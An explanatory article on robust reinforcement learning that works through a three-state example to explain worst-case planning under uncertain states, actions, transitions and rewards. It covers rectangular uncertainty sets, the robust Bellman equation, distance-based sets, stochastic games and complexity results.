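# Robust reinforcement learning under uncertain states, actions, transitions and rewards

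## Background: making decisions with a model that may be wrong

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program that makes a series of decisions) learns by trial and error which decisions earn the most reward. Robust reinforcement learning deals with agents whose working environment differs from the one they learned in. Such differences are common. Robots, for example, often learn in simulators because practice on physical machines is expensive, and a simulator rarely has every mass and friction coefficient right. In their survey *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Moos, Hansel and colleagues (2022) note that even slight errors in such parameters can determine whether a trained agent succeeds. A robust method therefore looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that performs well across a stated range of possible environments.

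The problem predates simulators. Operations researchers faced it decades ago, when they planned with probabilities they had estimated from limited records and could not fully trust.

### The decision problem when the model is right

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. The number $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $r(s,a,s')$ is the reward for that move. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

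A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Such a policy is stationary: it treats a state the same way on every visit. More general policies may consult the whole history of states and actions. The usual measure of a policy's success is its expected discounted return,

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ when the agent follows $\pi$ and the world moves according to $P$. In words, add up all the rewards, count later ones for less, and average over chance. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the process stops after any given step, so that $\gamma=0.9$ describes a run of ten steps on average.

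The value function breaks the return down by starting point:

$$v^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\;\middle|\;\text{start in }s\right].$$

This is what the agent can expect to collect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$ from there on. The values under the best possible policy satisfy the Bellman equation,

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\right].$$

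The value of a state is the immediate reward from its best action plus the discounted value of the state that action leads to. The unknown $v$ appears on both sides of the equation, which has exactly one solution. Value iteration approaches this solution by starting with a guess for the values, putting it into the right-hand side, taking the result as the new guess, and repeating. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so at $\gamma=0.9$ it takes 44 passes to bring the error below one percent of its initial size. In every state, an optimal policy takes an action that attains the maximum. It needs no memory or randomness, though it may need them when the model is uncertain.

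A small example from Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, makes this concrete. There are three states: a start state, a good state $G$ and a bad state $B$. From the start, action $a_1$ leads to $G$ with probability $p$ and to $B$ otherwise, and action $a_2$ does so with the two probabilities swapped. $G$ pays 1, $B$ pays 0, and both return the agent to the start whatever it does there. Suppose that $p=1$ and that the agent knows it. Then $a_1$ always reaches $G$, and with $\gamma=0.9$ the Bellman equation reduces to two lines, $v(\text{start})=0.9\,v(G)$ and $v(G)=1+0.9\,v(\text{start})$. Putting the second into the first gives

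$$v(\text{start})=\frac{0.9}{1-0.81}\approx 4.74,$$

the best return anyone can get in this world. For other values of $p$, a policy that always plays $a_1$ earns $p$ times this amount.

### Where the model can go wrong

A single time step runs through a short chain:

true state → observation → chosen action → executed action → next state and reward

In an ordinary MDP, the observation equals the true state, the executed action equals the chosen one, and the agent's model has the correct transition probabilities and rewards. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) defines a separate robust problem for errors in each of these: states, actions, transitions and rewards.

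The first is the observation. The agent acts on what its sensors report, but the next state depends on the true state, and sensor errors or blind spots make the two differ. In the small example, one policy plays $a_1$ everywhere. Another plays $a_1$ at the start but $a_2$ in $G$ and $B$, where the choice has no consequences. Both are optimal by the Bellman equation and have the same natural return, meaning the return when nothing is perturbed, of 4.74. If a faulty sensor reports $G$ whenever the agent is at the start, the first policy still earns 4.74, but the second plays $a_2$ at the start, lands in $B$ every time and earns nothing. Researchers who study deliberate versions of this fault use the state-adversarial MDP, in which an adversary alters what the agent sees but not the true state.

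The action carried out may also differ from the one the policy chose, because motors are noisy, have limited power and sometimes fail. If a fault swaps the two actions at random one time in ten, the return of the first policy drops from 4.74 to 4.26.

Even a correctly executed action can have unexpected consequences, because the transition probabilities may differ from those in the agent's model. An agent whose model has $p=1$ earns 3.79 if the true value is $p=0.8$, and nothing if it is $p=0$. Finally, the model's rewards may be wrong even if its transition probabilities are right. If $G$ actually gives a reward of 0.2 and $B$ gives 0.5, the agent that heads for $G$ collects 0.95 when it could have collected 2.37.

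### Planning for the worst case

The most natural way to handle an unknown $P$ is to estimate it and then solve the MDP as if the estimate were exact. This single best guess is called the nominal model. In practice, it can be a factory-set approximation or a simulator of the real system, according to *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026). Grand-Clément explains that returns depend on the transition probabilities in a complicated way, so a policy that performs well under the estimate may not perform well under a model close to it.

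Robust methods replace the single guess with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, which contains every model that the designer considers plausible. With a finite record of past transitions, the set might contain all models whose entries lie within some $\epsilon$ of the observed frequencies, with a smaller $\epsilon$ where there are more observations. Other designers choose a measure of distance between probability distributions and admit everything within a fixed radius of the nominal model. *DR-SAC* (2025), a recent method for training neural-network policies, does this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The radius is a perturbation budget: it limits how much may change. Given the set, the worst-case objective is

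$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;R(\pi,P).$$

The formula is usually interpreted as a game in which the agent commits to a policy, and then an adversary, sometimes called Nature, picks the model in $\mathcal{P}$ under which that policy performs worst. The adversary may be only a mathematical device or a second program that learns alongside the agent. Xu and colleagues use the same formula for all four kinds of uncertainty and change only what the adversary controls: the observed state, the action, the transitions or the rewards. A robust MDP is an MDP with an uncertainty set over its transition probabilities and sometimes over its rewards.

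In the small example, robustness changes the best policy only if the uncertainty set is large enough. Suppose the nominal value is $p=0.8$. If the designer trusts it to within 0.2, the worst case for $a_1$ is $p=0.6$, and always playing $a_1$ remains the best policy, with a guaranteed return of 2.84. Past a radius of 0.3, the set includes models in which $a_2$ is the better action. The best guarantee then comes from choosing between the actions with a fair coin at every visit to the start, which earns 2.37 whatever $p$ is. Randomizing helps because the adversary can exploit any fixed choice.

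Two other approaches to model uncertainty are easy to confuse with this one. The first is to average over the possible models. If $p=0$ and $p=1$ seem equally likely, then always playing $a_1$, always playing $a_2$ and tossing a coin all have the same average return of 2.37, but only tossing a coin guarantees that average whichever model is correct. The second is far more pessimistic. Moos and colleagues describe an early proposal by Heger in which the adversary picks the worst possible next state at every step, which removes chance from the problem. At $p=0.8$ either action might lead to $B$, so both are worth nothing under this criterion. A robust MDP keeps transitions random and assumes only the worst transition probabilities within the set.

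If the true model lies in $\mathcal{P}$, the return is guaranteed not to fall below the worst-case value. When the set is built from data and contains the true model with probability 95 percent, this guarantee holds with at least that probability. The guarantee does not cover models outside the set, so the choice of set matters as much as the algorithm that solves the problem.

### Noise or opponent, before or after training, fixed or changing

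Uncertainty in the same component, such as the action, can pose different problems, depending largely on whether the perturbation is random noise or chosen by a deliberate opponent. Suppose that exactly one action is swapped during a run of the example with $p=1$. If a random fault affects the tenth decision, it lowers the agent's return by about 0.14. An opponent would change the first decision, where rewards are discounted least, and lower the return by 0.9. Xu and colleagues point out that many methods train against an adversary even when the only concern is natural faults. Whether this is a reasonable substitute depends on how likely natural faults are to be as harmful as the adversary's choices.

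Performance against noise is also a poor guide to performance against an opponent. Moos and colleagues recount an experiment in which Littman trained players for a simple two-player soccer game. Some used ordinary Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, and others used a version that assumes the opponent will make the strongest possible reply. All of them did well against an opponent that moved at random. Littman then stopped training each player and trained a new challenger to beat it. Against these challengers, the ordinary Q-learning players won no games, while the players trained to expect the strongest reply won about 35 percent.

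The timing of a perturbation also matters. During training, false rewards or observations can teach the agent a bad policy. If someone swaps the payoffs of $G$ and $B$ while the agent learns, it will learn to play $a_2$, which earns nothing once the correct payoffs are restored. After training, the policy no longer changes, but a perturbation can mislead a sound policy or put it in an environment it was not built for. Xu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose rewards and dynamics can be poisoned during training and whose actuators can be manipulated afterwards. Robust training makes this distinction less clear, because it often adds perturbations on purpose during learning so that the policy will withstand them later.

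Then there is the question of whether the unknown model stays put. Suppose the agent knows that either $p=0$ or $p=1$, and that whichever is true will remain true. A stationary policy can guarantee only the coin-toss return of 2.37. But Grand-Clément shows that an agent with a memory can do much better: it tosses the coin once, sees where it lands, works out which model is true, and plays the right action from then on. Its guaranteed return is

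$$0.9\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{0.81}{1-0.81}\right)\approx 4.29.$$

If the adversary can choose a new $p$ at every step, past outcomes give no information about the current $p$, and the guarantee falls back to 2.37. The advantage of memory also depends on the set of possible values. If $p$ could take any value between 0 and 1, an adversary that had to choose it once and keep it would choose $p=0.5$, where learning $p$ doesn't help.

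An adversary that can change the model can also keep it fixed, so a guarantee against a changing model also holds against a fixed one. However, an agent that plans for a changing model gives up whatever it could have learned about a fixed one while acting. Grand-Clément classifies changing adversaries by whether they see the current state and action, only the current state, or neither before choosing the transition probabilities for a step.

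### How the field developed

Silver (1963) studied MDPs with uncertain transition probabilities in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology technical report, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, treated the problem as a game, with a pessimistic max-min version and an optimistic max-max version, and adapted a standard MDP algorithm to both. They also gave a Bayesian formulation, which weighs the possible models by their probability. The theory that researchers now build on came about three decades later. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, started from the observation that optimal policies can be very sensitive to transition probabilities, while estimates of those probabilities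 are often far from accurate. Iyengar, in *Robust dynamic programming*, a 2002 report published in a journal in 2005, proved that the main results for ordinary MDPs still hold if the uncertainty set is rectangular, which roughly means that the adversary chooses transition probabilities separately for each state and action.

A second line of work came from control engineering. Since the 1980s, engineers had designed controllers that minimise a system's sensitivity to the worst possible disturbance, an approach called H∞ control. Morimoto and Doya brought the idea to reinforcement learning in a 2000 conference paper, followed by a journal version in 2005. When deep reinforcement learning replaced tables of values with neural networks, researchers could train adversaries as well as agents. The networks also had a weakness already known from image recognition, where small changes to the input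 can mislead them. The older work is still the common reference point, and *Robust Successor Features* (2026) introduces the subject through the 2005 papers of Morimoto and Doya, Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui.

In their survey, Moos and colleagues sort this literature by what the adversary controls. In transition-robust designs, the adversary picks the transition probabilities from an uncertainty set, and the survey includes uncertain rewards in this category. In disturbance-robust designs, it applies outside forces, for example to imitate a change in mass or friction. In action-robust designs, it interferes with the agent's decisions, and in observation-robust designs, it distorts what the agent perceives. Xu and colleagues have no separate class for outside forces, so they would count a gust of wind that pushes a walking robot off course as an altered transition, while Moos and colleagues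 would count it as a disturbance.

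## The worst-case Bellman equation for uncertain transition probabilities

The ordinary Bellman equation finds the best policy for one known model by treating each state separately. Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed that a similar equation works when the planner knows only that the model lies in an uncertainty set, if the set is rectangular. Without rectangularity, robust MDPs can be extremely hard to solve.

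### Why the general problem is hard

In a robust MDP, the agent may use any policy, including one that depends on the whole history. The adversary picks a single model from the set $\mathcal{P}$ before the run begins and keeps it. Grand-Clément proves that the agent always has a policy with the highest possible worst-case return. He also proves that every policy has a worst model if $\mathcal{P}$ is compact (bounded and including its own boundary). Finding such a policy or model may be impractical, however.

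One difficulty is that, in general, the best action may depend on everything the agent has seen, and the number of possible histories grows without limit. In the example from the previous section, where the possible models are $p=0$ and $p=1$, an agent that remembers its first outcome guarantees 4.29, compared with 2.37 for the best memoryless policy.

The best policy may also depend on where the agent starts, which never happens in an ordinary MDP. Suppose one unknown number governs the transitions in two states, and a high value hurts the agent in one state while a low value hurts it in the other. If a coin toss decides the starting state, the adversary must compromise between the two. Grand-Clément gives a case of this kind in which no policy that is best for the coin toss is also best when the agent starts in one of the two states.

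Even the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be hard to compute. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Goh and colleagues that uses the Hamiltonian-cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether a round trip through towns joined by one-way streets can visit every town exactly once. This problem is NP-hard, and most computer scientists doubt that any algorithm can solve all large cases in a reasonable time.

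The proof turns the map into a robust MDP. Each town becomes a state with only one action. The agent starts in its home town and earns a reward of 1 whenever it is there and 0 elsewhere. The adversary chooses the probability that the agent takes each street, and tries to keep it away from home. The only restriction is that the probabilities on the streets into each town, like those on the streets out of it, must add up to 1.

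Under this restriction the agent visits all the towns on its route equally often in the long run. On a map with $n$ towns, the average time between visits home therefore cannot exceed $n$ steps. Irregular visits with the same average would give the agent more, because an early visit gains more from discounting than an equally late one loses. The return is therefore at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{n}},$$

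and the adversary can push it down to this value only by bringing the agent home after exactly $n$ steps every time. That requires a round trip through all $n$ towns. With five towns and $\gamma=0.9$ the bound is 2.44, so anyone who can tell whether the worst-case return is 2.44 or higher can also tell whether the map has a round trip.

The difficulty arises because the restriction on arrivals links the probabilities in different towns. If the adversary could choose each town's probabilities separately, it would face an ordinary planning problem.

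### Rectangular uncertainty sets

Rectangularity removes such ties. An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if it is a product of separate sets, one for each state:

$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s}\mathcal{P}_s,$$

where $\mathcal{P}_s$ contains the transition probabilities that the adversary may choose in state $s$, for all actions together. Its choice in one state then puts no limits on its choice in another. The set is sa-rectangular if it also splits by action,

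$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal{P}_{s,a},$$

so that the adversary chooses independently for each state-action pair. Every sa-rectangular set is s-rectangular, but not the other way round.

A set of models is s-rectangular if combining the transition probabilities for some states from any model in the set with those for the remaining states from any other always produces a model that is also in the set. The set of models for a robot of unknown mass does not meet this condition, because the same mass affects the robot's movements in every state. A designer who uses a rectangular set anyway includes models in which the robot is heavy in one place and light in another, and may get an overly cautious policy.

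The rectangularity assumption lets the planner work state by state. In an ordinary MDP, the agent's choice of action in one state does not restrict its choice in another, which makes the problem easy to solve. Rectangularity gives the adversary the same freedom in choosing transition probabilities. If the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP with the same states. Its "actions" in state $s$ are the elements of $\mathcal{P}_s$, and its rewards are the agent's with the sign reversed. Standard methods then find a single model that is worst for the agent from every starting state.

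### The robust Bellman equation

When the agent also chooses its policy, the equation for the optimal worst-case values is

$$v(s)=\max_{\pi(s)}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_s}\;\sum_{a}\pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\right].$$

In each state, the agent picks probabilities for its actions, and the adversary then picks the worst transition probabilities allowed there. The right-hand side of the equation, called the robust Bellman operator $T$, turns one table of values $v$ into another. A solution of the equation is a table that $T$ leaves unchanged.

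There is exactly one such table because $T$ is a contraction. Take two tables $v$ and $w$ whose entries differ by at most $d$. For any fixed action and transition probabilities, the double sum is a weighted average of the terms in brackets. Replacing $v$ with $w$ changes each of these terms by at most $\gamma d$, so their average also changes by at most $\gamma d$. Since this holds for every choice of probabilities, the smallest and largest averages also change by at most $\gamma d$. So $Tv$ and $Tw$ differ by at most $\gamma d$, and applying $T$ repeatedly makes any starting table converge to the same solution.

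This argument does not use rectangularity. For any compact set $\mathcal{P}$, we can let $\mathcal{P}_s$ contain the transition probabilities that the models in $\mathcal{P}$ have in state $s$. The equation then has exactly one solution. But if $\mathcal{P}$ is not rectangular, this solution gives the value against a stronger adversary, who can combine parts of different models.

For an sa-rectangular set the equation becomes simpler:

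$$v(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\;\sum_{s'}P(s')\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\right].$$

The adversary's worst response to an action no longer depends on how often the agent chooses each action. Randomizing therefore doesn't help the agent, and some deterministic memoryless policy is optimal.

With an s-rectangular set, one choice by the adversary may affect several actions at once. A choice that hurts one action may help another, and the agent can exploit this by randomizing. Grand-Clément shows that the agent needs to mix at most $\dim(\mathcal{P}_s)+1$ actions in state $s$, so two actions are enough if a single unknown number describes the uncertainty there. The optimal probabilities can still be irrational. In one of his examples, with two states and $\gamma=1/2$, the optimal policy plays the first action with probability $\sqrt{3}-1\approx 0.732$.

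In the s-rectangular case, the set of models must also be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its models. Some memoryless policy is then optimal among all policies, from every starting state, and it makes no difference whether the agent or the adversary commits first. Without convexity, the solution of the equation still gives the best memoryless policy, but a policy with memory may do better. Convexity is unnecessary for sa-rectangular sets.

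| Compact uncertainty set | Can the agent need memory? | Can it need to randomize? |
|---|---|---|
| sa-rectangular | No | No |
| s-rectangular and convex | No | Yes |
| s-rectangular, not convex | Yes | Yes |
| Not rectangular | Yes | Yes |

### Robust value iteration

Because $T$ is a contraction, value iteration works much as it does in an ordinary MDP:

1. Start with any table of values, such as all zeros.
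2. In every state, find the adversary's worst reply and the agent's best choice against it, using the current values.
3. Replace the old values with the results, all at once.
4. Stop when no value changes by more than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$ in a pass. The table from before that pass is then within $\epsilon$ of the solution.
5. In every state, use the action probabilities that attained the maximum in the last pass.

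The resulting policy has a worst-case return within $2\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimum. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, this bound is 0.18, and the method stops once no value changes by more than 0.001. If the first pass changes no value by more than 1, the method takes at most 70 passes. The number of passes grows no faster than in an ordinary MDP. The extra work is in step 2, where the planner solves a small optimization problem for every state or state-action pair.

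Policy iteration is an alternative that computes the worst-case values of the current policy, improves the policy in every state, and repeats. It often needs few rounds, but each round involves solving the adversary's MDP in full.

### The same example with three uncertainty sets

In the small example, action $a_1$ leads from the start to the good state $G$ with probability $p$, and $a_2$ does so with probability $1-p$. Changing $p$ from 1 to 0 therefore swaps the effects of the two actions.

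Suppose first that only $p=0$ and $p=1$ are possible. This set is s-rectangular, because the start is the only state with any uncertainty, but it is not convex. If the agent plays $a_1$ with probability $x$, it reaches $G$ with probability $xp+(1-x)(1-p)$. Since $G$ is worth exactly 1 more than $B$, the robust Bellman equation reduces to

$$v(\text{start})=0.9\left[0.9\,v(\text{start})+\max_x\min_p\{xp+(1-x)(1-p)\}\right].$$

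At $x=0.5$ the agent reaches $G$ half the time, whatever $p$ is. With any other $x$, the adversary can push that probability below one half. The equation therefore becomes $0.19\,v(\text{start})=0.45$, so the best memoryless policy guarantees a value of 2.37 from the start state. Value iteration starting from zeros gives $v(\text{start})$ as 0, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.81 in its first four passes and climbs towards 2.37.

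An agent with memory raises the guarantee to 4.29, even though the set is s-rectangular, because its first outcome reveals which model is true.

If the adversary can use any mixture of the two models, $p$ can be any number from 0 to 1. This set is convex, and the robust Bellman equation does not change because its inner minimum is always attained at $p=0$ or $p=1$. But the adversary can now choose $p=0.5$, which leaves the agent nothing to learn, so the best guarantee falls back to 2.37.

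Finally, if the adversary can set the success probability of each action separately, it sets both to zero, so every action leads to $B$ and the guarantee is 0. The designer may have known that at least one of the two actions reaches $G$ with probability at least 1/2, but an sa-rectangular set cannot include this constraint because the two probabilities vary independently.

### Choosing a distance

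When $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ contains all distributions within some distance of the nominal probabilities $\hat P$, the choice of distance determines which errors the policy withstands and how much computation each pass takes.

Suppose an action has three possible next states, with nominal probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Let $y(s')$ stand for the bracket $r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')$, and suppose it equals 10, 6 and 0 in these states. The ordinary Bellman equation values this action at 6.8, which makes it better than an alternative worth 6 for certain.

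The simplest uncertainty sets limit how far the transition probabilities can move from their nominal values. An interval set limits the change in each probability, and an L1 set limits the sum of the absolute changes. (Total variation is half that sum, so it gives the same sets with a different scale.) The worst case is easy to find in both, because the adversary moves probability from the best next states to the worst as far as the set allows.

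A chi-square set limits $\sum_{s'}(P(s')-\hat P(s'))^2/\hat P(s')$, which gives a change more weight when the nominal probability is small. For a budget $\rho$, the worst-case value is the nominal mean minus $\sqrt{\rho\times\text{variance}}$, provided this requires no negative probability. The variance here is 14.56, so a budget of 0.1 lowers the value from 6.8 to 5.59.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_{s'}P(s')\ln(P(s')/\hat P(s'))$, also measures changes relative to the nominal probabilities. Its worst case has a convenient dual formula, which replaces the search over distributions with a search over a single number $\lambda$:

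$$\min_{P:\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|\hat P)\le\rho}\;\sum_{s'}P(s')\,y(s')=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\left\{-\lambda\ln\sum_{s'}\hat P(s')\,e^{-y(s')/\lambda}-\lambda\rho\right\}.$$

At $\lambda=0$, the expression is defined as its limit. With $\rho=0.05$, the right-hand side is 5.50 at $\lambda=10$, 5.42 at $\lambda=20$, and reaches its maximum of 5.55 near $\lambda=12.9$. Every $\lambda$ gives a value at or below the true worst case, so a planner who stops the search early may be too cautious but won't overestimate the worst-case value. The worst distribution multiplies each nominal probability by $e^{-y(s')/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1, which shifts probability smoothly towards the bad outcomes.

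A Wasserstein set limits how much probability the adversary can move, multiplied by the distance between the next states it moves it between. Suppose the three next states lie in a row, one unit apart. Moving probability from the middle state to the worst lowers the agent's expected value by 6 per unit of probability times distance, while moving it from the best to the middle lowers it by only 4. The adversary therefore takes probability from the middle state.

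The table gives each set a budget that lowers the action's value to about 5.6, so that the safe alternative becomes the better choice.

| Set | Budget | Worst probabilities | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0.12 for each probability | 0.380, 0.300, 0.320 | 5.60 |
| L1 | 0.24 in total | 0.380, 0.300, 0.320 | 5.60 |
| Chi-square | 0.1 | 0.367, 0.320, 0.313 | 5.59 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.05 | 0.372, 0.305, 0.323 | 5.55 |
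| Wasserstein | 0.2 | 0.500, 0.100, 0.400 | 5.60 |

These sets seem interchangeable until we add a fourth next state, a fall worth −20, with a nominal probability of zero. Chi-square and Kullback–Leibler sets, in the form given here, never allow a positive probability where the nominal one is zero, so their values stay at 5.59 and 5.55. Under the L1 set, the adversary moves 0.12 of probability from the best state to the fall, and the value drops to 3.20. The interval set now lets the adversary worsen two probabilities at once, which gives 2.48. Under the Wasserstein set, the value depends on how far away the fall is. It is 2.80 if the fall is one unit beyond the worst of the three original states, and it stays at 5.60 if the fall is ten units beyond.

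Kullback–Leibler and chi-square sets therefore suit a designer who trusts the nominal model about which transitions are possible but not about their probabilities. They do not protect against transitions that a simulator leaves out.

All these examples give each action its own budget, which makes the set sa-rectangular. A designer can instead set one budget shared by all actions in a state. This makes the set s-rectangular, and the adversary has to divide its budget among the actions the agent might play.

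### Transition probabilities that change during a run

So far the adversary has chosen one model and kept it. In other versions of the problem, it picks new transition probabilities at every step, and the result depends on what it sees before choosing. Grand-Clément shows that this timing has the same effect as a form of rectangularity.

If the adversary sees the current state and action, the agent's best guarantee is the same as for the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains $\mathcal{P}$. In the example with $p=0$ or $p=1$, the adversary sees the agent's action and then picks the $p$ that sends the agent to $B$, so the guarantee is 0. If the adversary sees the state but not the action, the best guarantee is what a memoryless policy can achieve over the smallest s-rectangular set that contains $\mathcal{P}$. In the example this is 2.37, compared with the 4.29 that a policy with memory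 can guarantee against a fixed model. A memoryless policy is optimal in both versions because past outcomes don't help predict the adversary's next choice. Problems with changing transition probabilities can therefore be easier to solve than problems with a fixed but unknown model.

If the set is already rectangular in the matching sense, an adversary that can change its choices does no more harm to a memoryless policy than the worst fixed model does.

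An adversary that chooses before it sees the state cannot mix parts of different models, so links between states still matter. It may do much better by changing models over time. One of Grand-Clément's examples has two states and one action, and the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it stays in the same state. The adversary picks a probability of moving to the first state, which must be the same from both states. By alternating between 0 and 1, it can make the agent switch states at every step and receive no reward. If it must keep one probability throughout, it can only reduce the agent's discounted return to 4.99 at $\gamma=0.9$. Because this adversary has to work out where the agent probably is, its task resembles a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the decision-maker does not fully see the state. The agent's best policy may also have to change over time.

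In another variant, the distributionally robust MDP, a new model is drawn at random at every step, and the adversary chooses the distribution it is drawn from. If the draws are independent across states and the agent never sees them, only the average model matters. The problem is then equivalent to a robust MDP whose uncertainty set consists of the possible average models, provided that this set is compact and convex.

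### The link to stochastic games

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953. Two players with opposite interests choose actions in each state, and their choices together determine the rewards and the next state. Satia and Lave noticed the similarity between these games and robust MDPs in their 1973 paper on robust MDPs.

An sa-rectangular robust MDP corresponds to a game in which the adversary sees the agent's action before picking the transition probabilities, so the agent gains nothing by randomizing. An s-rectangular robust MDP with a convex set corresponds to a game in which both players move simultaneously, so randomizing can help the agent, as it does in rock-paper-scissors.

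The match is not exact, because players in a stochastic game may respond to each other's past moves, while the adversary in a robust MDP commits to one model at the start. This difference does not matter for discounted returns and the compact sets discussed here, since both players have optimal strategies that do not depend on the past, but it can matter for other objectives. When the agent maximizes its average reward per step, known results for turn-based games carry over to sa-rectangular sets with finitely many models, and some deterministic memoryless policy is optimal. The main theorem for simultaneous games with average rewards relies on strategies that use the history, so it does not carry over directly to s-rectangular sets.

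### How far rectangularity can be weakened

Many real uncertainties are not rectangular, so researchers have looked for a weaker assumption that still supports a Bellman equation. Theorems from 2026, which Grand-Clément presents in his notes, largely rule this out. For a compact convex uncertainty set, the robust Bellman equation gives the correct answer for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor only if the set is s-rectangular. With at least two states and two actions, s-rectangularity is also necessary for a weaker goal, that every choice of rewards and discount factor has a policy that is optimal from every starting distribution, even if the policy may use memory. The proofs need only problems in which a single step counts.

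These theorems leave an opening, because they require the method to work for all possible rewards. Some other sets are manageable if the reward depends on the current state and action but not on the next state. One example is the r-rectangular set, in which a few uncertain distributions $w_1,\dots,w_r$, called factors, drive all transitions:

$$P(s,a,s')=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{s,a}(i)\,w_i(s').$$

The weights $u_{s,a}(i)$ are known, and the adversary chooses each factor independently. The same factor can appear in many states, as when the weather affects every route of a delivery firm, so the set is usually not rectangular. But if the rewards do not depend on the next state, the adversary wants every factor to lead to next states with low values, and the same choice is worst in every state. The robust Bellman equation is then correct, and a deterministic memoryless policy is optimal. The link between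 states does not make the policy less cautious, because the guarantee is the same as for the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains the original set.

If the rewards depend on the next state, the adversary's aims in different states can conflict, and the difficulties of the general case return even with a single factor. In an example with two states, the best memoryless policy guarantees −3.33 at $\gamma=0.9$, while a policy that remembers one early outcome guarantees −2.66. Computing the worst-case return of a fixed policy is again NP-hard. Replacing next-state rewards with their averages, as one can in an ordinary MDP, doesn't work here because the averages depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

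Another approach keeps the product structure but softens the worst-case objective. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, treat the unknown model as random and score a policy by a risk measure, a rule that turns the distribution of its possible returns into one number. The rule might be the average, the minimum, or a return that the policy exceeds with 95 percent probability. Among rules that depend only on the distribution of returns, and under mild technical conditions, only the worst case, the best case and the average are compatible with a Bellman equation.

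Benyamine and colleagues note that even planning for the average is efficient only if a new model is drawn at random at every step. If one model is drawn and kept, the problem is NP-hard. A planner who wants a compromise, such as the 95 percent rule, has to use other methods. These include adding information about past rewards to the state, improving the policy directly by gradient steps, and applying a risk measure at every step instead of once to the total return.

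### How hard the rectangular problem is

Rectangularity makes robust planning much easier, but perhaps not as easy as ordinary planning. The standard comparison is how hard it is to decide whether any policy guarantees at least a given return. Linear programming can decide this for ordinary MDPs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

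The computational complexity of robust MDPs depends partly on how the input describes the uncertainty set. Earlier work covered sets given as a list of their corners. In practice, designers usually describe a set by inequalities, such as upper and lower limits on each probability, and a short list of inequalities can define a set with an enormous number of corners. The exact complexity for this format remained open until Pérez (2026) studied it in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*.

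For sa-rectangular sets, Pérez proves that computing the worst-case return of a fixed deterministic memoryless policy can be done in polynomial time, in contrast to the Hamiltonian-cycle result for general sets. Deciding whether a good enough policy exists is in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. If the discount factor is fixed in advance, robust policy iteration finds an optimal policy in polynomial time. For s-rectangular sets, where the optimal probabilities may be irrational, the known upper bound is weaker. An algorithm can decide whether a good enough policy exists using polynomial memory, but perhaps not in polynomial time.

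Pérez also shows why a polynomial-time algorithm for every discount factor would be surprising. One can translate parity games, two-player games used to check the correctness of software, into robust MDPs, so such an algorithm would also solve parity games in polynomial time. Whether that is possible is a long-standing open question. This is consistent with the result for fixed discount factors because the known bound on policy iteration grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is huge when $\gamma$ is very close to 1, even if $\gamma$ takes only a few digits to write down.

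Robust MDP methods can also compute bisimulation metrics, which measure how differently two states of an MDP behave. Pérez shows that a bisimulation metric equals the value function of a specially built robust MDP. In experiments, robust policy iteration computed these metrics more efficiently than the standard method of repeatedly updating the distances.

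## Learning policies that withstand changed dynamics

Robust value iteration assumes the nominal transition probabilities are known. A learning agent has to estimate them from samples, which record the state that followed each action in a simulator or on a real machine. All these samples come from the nominal model, but the policy must perform well in the worst model near it. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that the data are the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and only the criterion for judging the policy changes.

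The most direct method, which is model-based, counts how often each next state follows each state-action pair, treats these frequencies as the nominal probabilities, and runs robust value iteration. Model-free methods, such as Q-learning, update their values directly from individual samples, which is harder when the target is a worst case.

### Why small samples make the worst case look too good

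An ordinary expected value is easy to estimate because the value of a single sampled next state is correct on average. This is not true of the worst-case expected value because, as *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2024) points out, the minimum over an uncertainty set is not a linear function of the nominal probabilities.

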